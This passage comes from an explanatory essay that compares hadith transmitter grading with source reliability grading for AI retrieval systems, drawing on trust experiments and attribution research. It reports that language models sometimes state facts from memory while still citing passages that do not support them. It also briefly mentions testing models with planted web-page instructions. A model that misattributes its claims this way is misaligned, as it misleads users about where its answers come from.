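Most people seldom visit unreliable sites, so the labels had little to change. A chatbot chooses sources for its users, and even someone who avoids unreliable sites may get an answer based on the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. Labels might therefore do more in a chatbot than they did in a news feed, but this is a guess until somebody repeats the experiment with a chatbot.

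Labels can affect trust. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants read comments with and without logical fallacies, which were labeled as written by a human, an AI or both, or given no label. Among the 415 participants who correctly remembered their label, trust averaged 3.69 for "human", 2.88 for "AI" and 2.71 with no label. Because these labels described authorship rather than reliability, the result doesn't show that a reliability grade would improve people's judgment.

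Warren and colleagues ran a larger experiment on chatbot answers, with 5,151 American adults. Each person saw one conversation, about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with an answer that was either right or wrong. The chatbot showed one of the following:

- no indicator;
- a label of high or low confidence, either in small type or in a more prominent bubble;
- a confidence of 85% or 30%;
- source icons, either alone or with wording that expressed confidence.

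Both confidence and source indicators had a small effect on what people thought of the chatbot. The effect disappeared when the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct. Participants were skeptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw.

It is reassuring that the label stopped influencing people once they learned the facts. But people who ask a chatbot a question usually don't learn the right answer a minute later, so they may act on their first impression.

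### How citations affect trust

Citations can reassure people who never look at them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans the answers that Google's AI Overviews gave to nine questions, on subjects from gun control to vaccines. They kept the text of each answer the same but varied what appeared with it, and participants rated each answer for accuracy, completeness and similar qualities. The table gives the average change in trust on a seven-point scale.

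| Feature | Compared with | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| References | No references | +0.091 |
| One invalid reference | All references valid | −0.021 |
| Colors showing certain and uncertain statements | No colors | −0.157 |
| Color on uncertain statements only | Colors on both kinds | −0.338 |
| "5–35% of users found this helpful" | "65–95%" | −0.213 |
| General explanation of how AI search works | No explanation | −0.011 |

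References raised trust slightly, and making one invalid had no significant effect, whether the link was dead or led to an irrelevant page. The true penalty for an invalid reference could plausibly be anything from zero to 0.05 points, which is at most about half of the gain from including references. But Li and Aral replaced only one reference in each altered answer, so their result doesn't show that people would overlook a whole list of bad ones.

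*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested how citations affect trust, including citations that were completely irrelevant. Each of 303 participants asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the links were search results for the answer, while for others they were taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

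People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one. Random citations raised trust less than valid ones. Even the valid citations could at best support an answer, not show where it came from, because the researchers found them after ChatGPT had written it.

Participants could see a link's address by moving the mouse over its number, but they did this for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%). When they checked an answer with random citations, they trusted it no more than an answer without citations (7.55 against 7.73, a difference that could be due to chance). Checking therefore seems to have removed the false reassurance of random citations. But people who checked also gave lower ratings in general, perhaps because they already doubted the answer.

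These participants were paid and had nothing at stake, so a patient asking about warfarin may be more careful. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 94.7% of 1,000 chatbot users said they verified answers some of the time. Even so, a designer should assume that most readers will not open a link. If readers check one answer in ten, a warning visible only after a click will reach about 10% of the people who need it.

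### A number, a grade or a reason

Most of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages to words, but they disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was correct, some as the share of the answer that was accurate, and some as the share that came from the cited source. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

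Readers can misread a source score in similar ways. TASS's score of 15 out of 100 is a total of points for journalistic practices, but a reader could easily think it means 15% of its stories are true. Even arbitrary numbers affect trust. Li and Aral chose their "found this helpful" percentages at random, and the difference in trust between low and high percentages was more than twice the increase from adding references.

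An ordered grade is harder to mistake for a probability than a numerical score is, and it can come with a rule for use, as Ibn Abi Hatim's levels did. "Do not rely on this alone" is more helpful to a patient than "0.4". But a grade needs a published definition, or readers will puzzle over its meaning, as scholars did over "good and sound".

Giving the reason for a low rating lets readers judge whether the problem matters for their question. A reader told that the Russian government owns TASS will be wary of its account of a Ukrainian border crossing but may accept it as a source for what the Kremlin announced. Someone who thinks NewsGuard is biased against conservative sites can look at the reason for a low score instead of just accepting or rejecting the number.

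Reasons take longer to read and can persuade people of false claims. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes an earlier experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources were associated with less reliance on wrong answers. But those explanations were arguments for the answer. A reason for a grade, such as "a supplement company owns this site", describes the source and is easier to check.

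None of these experiments compared the three forms as source grades, so any recommendation rests partly on judgment. A short grade followed by one concrete reason, both visible without a click, seems best for most readers. The number and the evidence behind it can go underneath for readers who want them. Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred such details in a section that opens within the chat, with an excerpt showing which words came from the source.

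Companies may resist showing warnings because warnings can lower trust. Li and Aral's color markings lowered it, but their figures suggest that most of the drop came from answers that marked only the uncertain statements. Trust seems to have dropped little for answers that also marked well-supported statements. A product could therefore show what other sources confirm as well as what they don't, much as al-Tirmidhi praised some reports and criticized others.

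### A model disclosure

The pharmacist's blog post about ibuprofen in an herbal pill can serve as an example. Suppose the system has checked 20 of the pharmacist's earlier posts and found 19 of them accurate, and it has found two other sites that repeat the claim. It could tell the patient on warfarin:

> This pill may contain ibuprofen, which can cause serious bleeding in people who take warfarin, so it would be safest to ask your pharmacist or doctor before you take it. The claim comes from a laboratory test of one bottle. I read about the test on the blog of the pharmacist who ordered it, and I have not seen the laboratory's own report. The claim is usable as a warning but unconfirmed. The pharmacist's earlier posts were accurate in 19 of the 20 cases checked, but nobody else has reviewed this one. Two other websites make the same claim, but both copied it from the blog. I found no second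 test.

The advice comes first in case the patient stops reading there. The rest identifies the laboratory as the origin and the blog as the intermediary, then gives a grade, the reason for it, and whether a search found independent confirmation. If a drug regulator later tested a different bottle and also found ibuprofen, the system could replace "unconfirmed" with "confirmed by a separate test" and link to the regulator's report.

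## How well narrator criticism worked on hadith

The hadith critics left grades for thousands of transmitters and explained in detail how they reached them. Since the late nineteenth century, academic historians have doubted whether the grades were right, while many Muslim scholars have defended the critics.

### The case for the critics

Defenders of narrator criticism point first to the amount of evidence behind it. Hadith critics graded transmitters mainly by comparing large bodies of reports, so they could return to the reports and correct a grade. According to Brown's account for the Yaqeen Institute, al-Bukhari lowered his rating of Muhammad ibn Humayd al-Razi from "good" to "weak", and critics in the 900s reassessed many verdicts from the 800s.

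Critics did not treat a narrator's fame as proof that his reports were reliable, either. Sufyan al-Thawri was one of the great early critics, but he regularly narrated hadiths that others considered unreliable. Despite al-Shadhakuni's unrivaled memory, critics excluded him for lying. They gave great weight to the verdicts of Ibn Uqda (d. 944), a fervent Shiite, even though they rejected his beliefs.

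They were strict, too. Al-Bukhari reportedly examined about 600,000 narrations and put about 7,400 of them in his collection, or 1.2%.

These are good reasons to think the critics were careful and often fair. The main academic objection is that people had altered the chains before the critics began to grade them.

### Did chains grow backward?

Joseph Schacht, a historian of Islamic law, made this argument in *A Revaluation of Islamic Traditions* (1949). He counted whom the law books of the late eighth century quoted. ("Successors" are the generation after the Companions.)

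| Law book | Prophet | Companions | Successors and later | Prophet's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik's *Muwatta* | 822 | 613 | 285 | 48% |
| Al-Shaybani's edition of the *Muwatta* | 429 | 628 | 122 | 36% |
| Abu Yusuf's *Athar* | 189 | 372 | 549 | 17% |
| Al-Shaybani's *Athar* | 131 | 284 | 556 | 13% |

His reasoning went roughly like this:

1. Early lawyers relied mostly on Companions and Successors. They would hardly have done so if they had known a ruling by the Prophet on every subject.
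2. Later books attribute many of the same rules to the Prophet, with complete chains. Somebody must have extended those chains, first from a Successor to a Companion and then to the Prophet.
3. If a writer in a legal dispute fails to mention a hadith that would have helped him win, the hadith probably did not exist yet.
4. Chains therefore improved with time. In Schacht's words, "the more perfect the isnad, the later the tradition".

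Schacht concluded that legal hadiths from the Prophet began to appear between about 740 and 770, more than a century after the Prophet's death. If so, a chain of respected names is poor evidence of authenticity, because a forger would choose those names. In *Origins of Muhammadan Jurisprudence* (1950), he called the critics' examination of chains "irrelevant for the purpose of historical analysis".

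One of Schacht's examples concerns whether a pilgrim may marry. The Meccans and Iraqis said yes, and a hadith reported that the Prophet had married Maymuna while on pilgrimage. The Medinans said no, and in other hadiths Maymuna's freedman and her nephew said that he had not been on pilgrimage at the time. Schacht believed that both sides had invented their stories. The contradiction shows that at least one side was wrong, but the other may have remembered correctly.

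The counts have another possible explanation. The historian Ahmed El Shamsy argues that the hadiths existed all along, and that lawyers began to collect and cite them systematically only after al-Shafi'i (d. 820) gave them overriding authority. Joshua Little discusses this view in his Oxford thesis, *The Hadith of ʿĀʾišah's Marital Age*, and finds it unlikely because Muslims already revered the Prophet's example, so a lawyer with a useful hadith had every reason to quote it. But Little limits Schacht's argument from silence to hadiths that would have helped the writer and supposedly circulated in the writer's region. This limit seems sensible, since a lawyer in Medina might never have heard a report known only in Basra.

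The critics knew that people extended chains, and al-Daraqutni caught one case in Muslim's own collection. So the dispute is about how many cases they missed.

### What a common link proves

A common link limits how much support later chains can add, and it can also help historians date a hadith. *Methods of Dating Early Legal Traditions* (Motzki, 2012) explains that Gautier Juynboll believed the oldest genuine common link was the author of the text and had made up the names between himself and the Prophet.

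A hadith critic and Juynboll could agree that ten students had heard a report from the same teacher. The critic would then trace the report further back through the sources the teacher named. Juynboll would generally reject those names because only the teacher's word supported them.

Michael Cook objected that even the common link could be false. Suppose Zayd invents a saying and claims that his teacher Amr heard it from Bakr. A rival hears the saying from Zayd but, not wanting to cite him, attributes it to another of Bakr's students. The two chains converge on Bakr, though he never heard the saying.

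In 1992 Cook tested Schacht's rules for dating hadiths from their isnads on three prophecies about the end of the world. He used prophecies because their content can reveal their age. If a prophecy predicts events correctly up to a certain year and then goes wrong, somebody probably composed it around that year. Cook dated each prophecy from its content and again from its isnads. Andreas Görke reports in a chapter of Berg's *Method and Theory in the Study of Islamic Origins* (2003) that the two dates disagreed in all three cases.

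A hadith about black banners shows how this can happen. In it, the Prophet foretells that his family will suffer until people with black banners come from the East and give them power. The chains converge on Ibrahim al-Nakha'i, who died in 714. But the text closely fits the revolution of about 747 to 750, when armies with black banners from eastern Iran brought the Abbasids, relatives of the Prophet, to power. Little (2024) concludes in *Revisiting the ʿĪsawiyyah Hadith* that Ibrahim is a false common link. He thinks a man who lived through the revolution probably composed the hadith, and that others borrowed it and gave it new chains.

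Three prophecies are a small sample, and political prophecies may have attracted more forgery than most subjects. Görke also argues that historians should check whether a hadith's isnads are genuine before using them to date it.

### Comparing texts as well as chains

Harald Motzki and Gregor Schoeler proposed such a check in the 1990s. They called this four-step method isnad-cum-matn analysis because it compares chains and texts together.

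1. Collect every surviving version of the report.
2. Draw the chains as a tree and mark where they converge.
3. Group the texts by shared wording, additions and omissions.
4. See whether the groups match the branches of the tree.

Suppose a teacher has three students, and each retells his report a little differently. If the later versions attributed to each student share that student's distinctive wording, the chains are probably genuine as far back as the teacher. A forger who copied the first student's text but attached the second student's chain would produce a version whose wording didn't match its chain.

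This also lets scholars use weaker evidence than Juynboll would accept. He usually wanted at least three lines to converge on a transmitter. Görke, Motzki and Schoeler argue in *First Century Sources for the Life of Muhammad* (2012) that two can be enough if the reports are long and the texts show that the lines are independent.

Christopher Melchert, who supervised Little's thesis, has pointed out an apparent contradiction. The method needs people to change the wording, or there would be no differences to compare, but it also needs later people to preserve those changes. A simple model suggests that this is possible within limits. Suppose every transmitter keeps a given phrase unchanged with probability *r*. The chance that one man changes the phrase and the next three preserve his version is

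(1 − r) × r³

This is about 1% if *r* is 0.99, 11% if it is 0.75, and 0.6% if it is 0.2. A report of 20 phrases would carry about two of that man's changes if *r* is 0.75, and usually none at the other two values. The method should therefore work best on long reports that people passed on fairly well, and worst on a single memorable sentence.

Even a good match dates a report only as far back as the common link. Motzki acknowledges that historians often can't tell whether the common link invented the report or heard it from someone else. Görke says the method's main purpose is to date reports, not to prove them authentic. Shoemaker, in *In Search of ʿUrwa's Sīra*, accepts that historians can often trace stories about the Prophet's life to al-Zuhri's generation. But he is unconvinced by most attempts to trace them one generation further, to al-Zuhri's teacher Urwa, because too few chains reach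 Urwa.

Experts can also get different dates when they apply the method to the same material. Pavel Pavlovitch studied seven reports about *kalala*, a disputed Qur'anic term in inheritance law, and dated two of them to before about 743. Motzki would date six of the seven to that period. Much of the difference comes from single-chain reports, some of which Pavlovitch excluded and Motzki would have used.

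### One hadith in more than 200 versions

Little's thesis examines a hadith that says the Prophet's wife Aisha was six or seven when she married him and nine when the marriage was consummated. Al-Bukhari and Muslim both included it in their collections. *A Summary of my PhD Research on the Aisha Hadith* (Little, 2023) describes collecting more than 200 versions and checking whether the texts attributed to each early transmitter resembled one another.

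| Transmitter | Died | Do the texts attributed to him or her form a group? |
|---|---|---|
| Isra'il ibn Yunus | 776–779 | Yes |
| Al-A'mash | 764–766 | Barely |
| Hisham ibn Urwa | 763–765 | Yes |
| Isma'il ibn Abi Khalid | 763–764 | Yes |
| Muhammad ibn Amr | 761–763 | Yes |
| Al-Zuhri | 741–742 | No |
| Urwa, Hisham's father | 711–720 | No |
| Aisha | 677–678 | No |

The comparison dates the hadith to the middle of the eighth century at the latest. It cannot show that the hadith is any older, because the versions attributed to earlier people contradicted one another or looked like copies of later ones. Hisham said he got the report from his father, Urwa. Little found no independent version from Urwa to compare with Hisham's, so this method cannot confirm or refute his claim.

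To go further, Little used other evidence. All the versions follow one formula, and Hisham's vague "six or seven" could have led to the different ages in the other versions. The people who first spread the hadith either lived in Iraq or, like Hisham, had moved there. The early Medinan books on law and the Prophet's life do not mention it, although several discuss his wives or the marriage of young girls. Little concludes that Hisham created the hadith in Iraq between 754 and 765, probably to defend Aisha, his great-aunt, against early Shiites.

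This conclusion is less secure than the dating. We would also expect the shared formula if Hisham had repeated his father's words and others had copied him. The report's absence from the Medinan books is better evidence, but the motive is conjecture. Four of Hisham's students also seem to have heard the report from him in Medina. Little rejects or doubts all four cases, partly because biographers report that one student was born after Hisham died and that another became unreliable after moving to Iraq. Little's study therefore relies on hadith scholars' own records of where people lived, when they died and how accurate they were, even though it challenges the two most trusted hadith collections.

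Muslims who accept the hadith point to its many chains, which they regard as independent. But some doubts about Hisham also come from within the tradition. According to New Lines' *Oxford Study Sheds Light on Muhammad's Underage Wife Aisha*, he was unreliable by the critics' own criteria after he moved to Iraq. Little found that the critics rejected some versions and accepted others, seemingly without systematically investigating where the hadith came from.

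### A sound hadith about the Antichrist

A prophecy in Muslim's collection is a more direct test of a good grade. In it, the Prophet says that 70,000 Jews of Isfahan, in Persia, will follow the Antichrist. The chains converge on al-Awza'i, a scholar whom critics rated reliable, and several critics called this version of the report correct.

In a 2022 article on his website, Islamic Origins, Little argued that the hadith refers to the Isawiyya, a Jewish messianic movement from Isfahan. The movement's rebellion probably began after 754, by which time everyone in the chain between al-Awza'i and the Prophet was dead. Little concluded that al-Awza'i had probably made up the hadith.

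Readers then found versions from Yahya ibn Abi Kathir, a teacher of al-Awza'i who died between 746 and 750. In a 2024 article, Little accepts that the material probably goes back to Yahya but maintains that al-Awza'i gave his version a false chain. The date of the movement is also uncertain, since one medieval source dates its rebellion to before 705. So it is unclear who composed the prophecy, but on any of these dates the movement arose after the Prophet's death.

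A Muslim who believes that God showed the Prophet the future can reply that the prediction came true. Little answers that clear and specific predictions in hadiths match events only up to about the time scholars recorded them in the surviving collections, which date from around 800 onward. We would expect this pattern if people had invented the predictions. But the argument depends on which predictions count as clear and specific, and a believer may judge that differently.

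### The exempt generation

Every complete chain includes a Companion, and Sunni critics did not grade Companions. Abu Zur'a considered anyone who criticized a Companion to be a heretic. Ibn Taymiyya (d. 1328) later explained that although one Companion had lied and another was a known drunkard, none had ever lied about the Prophet.

Brown gives a practical reason as well as the religious one. Al-Zuhri, the earliest critic, had met only the youngest Companions, and later critics had met none, so they had no real way to test a Companion's honesty or accuracy. The six main Sunni collections include hadiths from 962 Companions.

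The religious argument concerns honesty, but an honest person can mishear or forget. If a Companion misunderstood the Prophet and everyone after him repeated the report perfectly, critics checking the transmitters would find nothing wrong. They could notice the mistake only if another Companion contradicted the report or its content seemed wrong.

### Verdicts from a distance

Ninth-century critics also graded narrators who had died a century or more earlier, and had to judge them from reports passed down by later transmitters. If two of those transmitters falsely attributed the same saying to a narrator, they would seem to confirm each other, and his grade might rise because of something he never said.

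Twelver Shiites, the largest branch of Shiism, do not exempt the Companions, but their scholars have argued at length about a related problem. Al-Najashi and al-Tusi, who wrote some of the main Twelver biographical works in the eleventh century, graded transmitters who had lived long before them, and they rarely said who had told them about these transmitters.

Muhammad Asif Muhsini (1935–2019) objected that nobody could check such verdicts on narrators, a problem now known as the Muhsini dilemma. A statement that a man was reliable is itself a report about the past, so a scholar who would reject a hadith with no chain of transmission needs a reason to accept a verdict that also has none.

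Abu al-Qasim al-Khoei (d. 1992), whose view is still dominant among Twelver scholars, held that the compilers were passing on the judgments of earlier authorities, and that the compilers' own reliability was reason enough to trust them. This is much like accepting a mursal report, one with a missing link in its chain of transmission, because of who transmitted it. Al-Shafi'i accepted such reports from Sa'id ibn al-Musayyab, but he knew whom Sa'id had left out.

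Some verdicts are missing. Ibrahim ibn Hashim al-Qummi appears in thousands of chains, yet neither al-Najashi nor al-Tusi explicitly calls him reliable. Sunni dictionaries often name the critic behind a verdict, so the verdict is easier to trace, but the critic may have lived long after the man he judged.

### The missing error rate

To measure how well the critics did, we would need a set of reports whose truth we knew from some other source. Let π be the share of reports that are authentic, *s* the share of authentic reports that critics accept, and *f* the share of false reports that they accept. Then

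share of all reports accepted = πs + (1 − π)f

Historians can estimate the left side by counting, but they don't know any of the three quantities on the right. Suppose the critics accepted 10% of all reports, and 10% were in fact authentic. Everything they accepted would be authentic if they chose perfectly, but only a tenth of it would be if they chose at random. The acceptance rate is the same either way, so al-Bukhari's rate of 1.2% measures his strictness but not his accuracy.

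Agreement among critics can't show how accurate their grades were, because they all worked from the same body of reports and graded transmitters partly by whether a transmitter's reports matched those of others. Historians can't simply check the grades against their own verdicts either, because isnad-cum-matn analysis also has no measured error rate. Its results depend on which chains a scholar admits, as the *kalala* reports show.

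Datable prophecies could provide a partial measure. A historian could collect all those that fit events after the Prophet's death and count how many the critics accepted as sound. For anyone who regards these prophecies as inventions, the count would give a value of *f* for prophecies. The Antichrist hadith alone can't give a rate, because Little picked it as an example. Even a full count would not show how many authentic reports the critics rejected, or how well they judged reports about law, where the motives for forgery were different.

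A designer who borrows the procedure for a retrieval system therefore gets well-documented rules whose accuracy nobody has measured. The designer can run a test that historians can't, by applying the rules to recent claims whose truth and route are both known, such as news reports that a court record later confirmed or refuted. The results should give *s* and *f* separately, because a system can get a low *f* just by rejecting nearly everything.

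## Where the comparison with narrators fails

Even a perfectly accurate version of the critics' method would not solve all of a retrieval system's problems. The critics graded people whose task was to repeat religious reports, but a retrieval system handles claims on every subject from a growing number of people, companies and software programs.

### What somebody said and what is true

Hadith critics mainly asked whether the Prophet had said something. The historian Ibn Khaldun (d. 1406) explains in *The Muqaddimah* why grading transmitters suits this question. Most religious reports contain commands, and Muslims had to act on a command whenever they could presume it was genuine. For reports about events, he first asked whether the event could have happened, and he saw no point in examining the transmitters if it could not.

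Ibn Khaldun's example is a story that Alexander the Great went to the bottom of the sea in a glass box to draw the monsters that were stopping him from building Alexandria. He objects that no ruler would take such a risk, and that a man in a closed box would soon die for lack of cool air. He was right about the danger but mistakenly thought the man's "vital spirit" would overheat. How well someone can judge whether a story is possible depends on how much they know about the world.

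For a claim on the web, the chance that a true statement reaches the reader intact is

P(the original is right) × P(the chain passes it on accurately)

If an author is right 60% of the time and the chain of transmission is 98% accurate, the claim that reaches the reader is right about 59% of the time (0.60 × 0.98). When the original speaker is the Prophet, a believer takes him to be always right, so only the chain needs checking.

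Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes a case where the original source was false. In early 2024 the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that no journal has reviewed) about "bixonimania", an eye condition they had made up. By April, Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were describing it as real. Some scientists also cited the preprints.

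A system could have traced these statements back to the preprints and found no gap or misquotation. Reading the preprints would have helped more, because they included thanks to colleagues at the Starship Enterprise and at least one included the sentence "This entire paper is made up," although a serious forger would not leave such clues.

A retrieval system should grade the author for being right and each later link in the chain for copying accurately, and it should keep these grades separate. Sunni critics exempted the Companions, the first link in their chains, from grading, but a retrieval system has to grade the author.

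### Knowledge without a chain

A language model also states facts that it learned in training, when its developers adjusted billions of numbers, called weights, to make it better at predicting text. The weights don't record which document each fact came from, so a model that relies on memory alone gives the equivalent of a matn without an isnad. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) describes this missing record as a main limitation of such models.

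Adding citations doesn't solve the problem. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took dates that appeared in both a model's answers and the retrieved passages, changed them throughout the passages, and asked the questions again. If the model repeated the original date, the date must have come from its memory. This happened with 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could classify, depending on the model. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of these claims still carried a citation, although no passage now contained the original date.

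The rate also depended on the size of the change. For one model, it was 4.6% when the researchers moved the date by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so the higher figure partly reflects how implausible the new dates were and may overstate how often the model had ignored the passage in the first place.

Programs that check whether a passage supports a claim could not distinguish remembered claims from the others. The best method compared the model's probabilities for the disputed word with and without the passages. It scored about 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Abbas and colleagues consider this too inaccurate to act on.

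AI developers have one advantage over the hadith critics. Shu'ba could test a living transmitter by giving him altered hadiths, but nobody could test a dead transmitter this way. A developer can rerun the same model with altered passages as often as necessary, provided that version is still available.

### Tracing answers to training data

Researchers have tried to supply the missing chain by searching the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) compares an answer from OLMo, a fully open model, with all 3.2 billion documents used to train it. It finds word-for-word matches, keeps the longest and rarest, and shows the documents that contain them within about five seconds. For a statement that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, it finds pages with the same words.

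A match between an answer and a training document shows that the model could have learned the words there, much as a shared city showed that a student could have met a teacher. Liu and colleagues warn that the matching documents are neither the cause of the answer nor evidence for it. Finding matches also requires access to the training data, which companies often keep secret.

Influence functions aim to identify causes. They estimate how an answer *a* would have changed if the developers had left out a training document *z*. Retraining the model once for every document would take far too long, so researchers use an approximation:

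influence of z on a = ∇L(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L measures how badly the model predicts a text, and ∇L shows how L changes as each weight changes. A document scores highly if learning from it would move the weights in a direction that makes the answer more likely. H⁻¹ corrects for the model being more sensitive to some weight changes than to others.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked whether high-scoring sentences contained the fact in question, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. They used small models of an old type. Even with the best method, no more than 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both names. In one analysis of a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% mentioned only one.

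Some of these facts may have no single source. When the researchers retrained the Wikipedia model without the sentences that paired the names, its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model could apparently work out or guess many answers from indirect hints, though the filter may also have missed sentences that used unfamiliar versions of a name. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes data that contributed to an answer from sources that support it.

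Hadith critics found a report easier to trace when many people had narrated it, but repetition makes it harder to trace what a language model says to the documents it was trained on. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model invented facts, so they knew which documents were responsible. When they increased the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, the share of those documents that one well-known method found fell from about 90% to below 10%.

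Part of the reason is that the usual calculation multiplies the signal from each word by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. If the model is 99% sure of a word, the signal shrinks to a hundredth of its size, so a well-learned fact produces only a weak signal. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document, which raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. An ordinary keyword search also did well in their test because the invented facts used distinctive words.

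Mo, Liu and colleagues (*DebugLM*, 2026) trained models to name the dataset behind an answer. The models named the right one about 96% of the time, but there were only five datasets and they were easy to tell apart. A small separate program that classified the answers was right 98% of the time. Naming a dataset can help a developer find a bad batch of training material, but it identifies a source little better than a hadith chain that cites "a group of people in Medina" in place of a named narrator.

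None of these methods supplies an isnad. A more promising approach is to keep facts outside the weights. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) trains a model to look up facts instead of memorizing them, and *Search From the Start* (2026) teaches a model, from the beginning of its training, to search. Software can log these lookups. For other models, a system with access to the training documents can retrieve them. In *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026), this raised a model's score on questions from 30.8 to 40.0. If nothing was looked up, the system should label the claim as coming from the model's memory and rely on it only as far as audits of that model justify.

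### People, domains and models

A transmitter known for lying usually kept that reputation for life, but the owner of a discredited website can drop its domain and register another for a few dollars. If a system gives known liars a score of 0.1 and unknown sites 0.5, liars have a reason to keep changing domains. The system can remove this incentive by giving unknown sites no more influence than discredited ones, but this also penalizes honest new sites. A liar can also buy a respected domain to inherit its good grade. Dating each grade and recording who owned the domain is a partial defense.

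Models differ from people in another way, because the same model may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. The first makes random mistakes, so on any question it has a 10% chance of being wrong. The second is always wrong about the same tenth of questions. If we ask each model three times and take the majority answer, the first is right with probability

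0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97%

while the second stays at 90%. A single accuracy grade hides this difference, so a developer should measure consistency as well.

A model has no character of the kind that hadith critics examined. Raja replies that the comparison is functional, which is why the ISNAD framework replaces uprightness with resistance to manipulation. A developer can test that resistance by planting instructions in web pages, but the result doesn't generalize as well as a judgment of character. A narrator's honesty about one teacher's hadiths was some evidence that he would be honest about another's, whereas a model that resists a hundred known attacks may still fail against a new one.

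### Old reports and new pages

In the fourteenth century, Ibn Khaldun wrote that nobody was publishing newly discovered hadiths any more. So many capable scholars had collected them that he thought a later one could not find any they had missed, and the remaining work was to correct the main collections. The body of reports was still growing when the early critics began, because forgers were active, but those forgers had to spread new reports by word of mouth or by hand.

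A language model removes that limit. Suppose a system grades 10,000 sources separately in each of 20 subjects, and each grade requires 100 audited claims. Auditors would have to check 20 million claims, and somebody using a language model could publish thousands of new sites before they finished.

Most pages never affect an answer, so a system can leave a source ungraded until one of its pages would change what the system tells a user. If that happens in 1% of a million questions, there are at most 10,000 cases to examine, and the system can begin with those where a mistake would be dangerous. This makes the work manageable, but the system has to answer cautiously or decline until the source is graded.

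### Preserving and interpreting

Hadith transmitters were meant to preserve a report, whereas a journalist picks one sentence from an hour-long speech, a scientist reanalyzes old data, and a language model condenses ten pages into a paragraph. A system that graded them all by how closely they kept the original wording would often give good work a low grade. A pharmacist who turns "concomitant use is contraindicated" into "do not take these together" would score badly for changing almost every word, even though the change helps the patient. The same system would give a higher grade to a reporter who turns "may raise the risk" into "raises the risk", because the wording barely changes even though the claim becomes stronger.

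The system should therefore compare what the two texts claim, and grade quotation and interpretation separately. Interpretation is harder to grade because the auditor has to understand the subject. Ibn Khaldun listed among the causes of false history transmitters who faithfully report what they saw or heard but misunderstand its significance.

Scientists also revise their claims. Raja acknowledges that the ISNAD framework assumes a claim is either true or false, and gives the mass of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, as an example that doesn't fit. The published figure, 125.1 GeV, is an estimate with a margin of error, and a later estimate may replace it without either being wrong. The software can record the replacement, but it has no rule for deciding whether two estimates conflict.

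For measurements, a standard rule already exists. If two independent estimates x₁ and x₂ have standard errors σ₁ and σ₂, one calculates

|x₁ − x₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Suppose one experiment gives 125.1 and another 125.5, each with a standard error of 0.2. The difference of 0.4 is about 1.4 times its own standard error of 0.28. Chance often produces differences of this size, and researchers generally start to suspect a conflict when the ratio is above 2. A program that compared only the digits would report a contradiction. Medical advice seldom comes with a standard error, so a system has to rely on dates and the stated reason for the change.

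### Claims that events can settle

Today's retrieval systems have an advantage over the hadith critics because they can check weather forecasts, election predictions and many claims about products against what happened. The critics could rarely check a report against the world, apart from failed predictions like the one al-Bukhari rejected.

One common measure for forecasts is the Brier score, the average of

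(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose it rains on nine days out of ten. A site that gave a 90% chance of rain every day scores (9 × 0.1² + 0.9²) / 10 = 0.09. A site that said 60% every day scores 0.18, which is worse. Neither score depends on what other sites said, so a source that is right when everyone else is wrong gets credit for it. Truth discovery can't offer that when the majority is mistaken.

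This repair works only where enough of a source's claims have been settled as true or false. Distinguishing a source that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time takes roughly 100 settled claims from each. Claims about a drug's long-term effects may take decades to settle, and claims about what a minister said in private may never be settled.

### Raja's other limits

Raja lists several more limits of the ISNAD framework, with a reply to most of them.

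| Limit | Raja's reply |
|---|---|
| A model's error rate changes with the prompt, the subject and the run | Use ordered grades, and a separate one for each subject |
| A new registry has no grades | Start with published test results and existing reputations |
| One team's grades rest on less than generations of scholarship | Present them with humility |
| Decimals look more precise than they are | Show the ordered grade as well |
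| Chains that look independent may share errors | Check for shared programs, model families and original sources |
| Records take up space and time | Chains are short, and the registry grows with the pipeline, not the number of claims |

The reply about changing error rates is only partly convincing. If a model's accuracy falls from 95% to 70%, a grade of "reliable" becomes as wrong as a score of 0.95, and only retesting reveals the change. Starting grades help less than Raja first hoped, because enough evidence to correct them may not arrive later.

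Raja may be too modest about the third limit. Generations of hadith scholars never measured how often their grades were wrong, so a few hundred audits against known answers could give a small team better evidence of accuracy than those scholars had.

Raja admits that the check for independence misses cases where two authors repeat the same commonly accepted mistake without sharing a program or a source. Looking for shared mistakes, as Dong and colleagues did, could catch some of these cases.

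The reply about storage suits a knowledge base built from a few textbooks. But the framework also counts original sources as transmitters, so on the open web the registry would grow with every new site. Raja did not test speed or storage.

### Grades for living people

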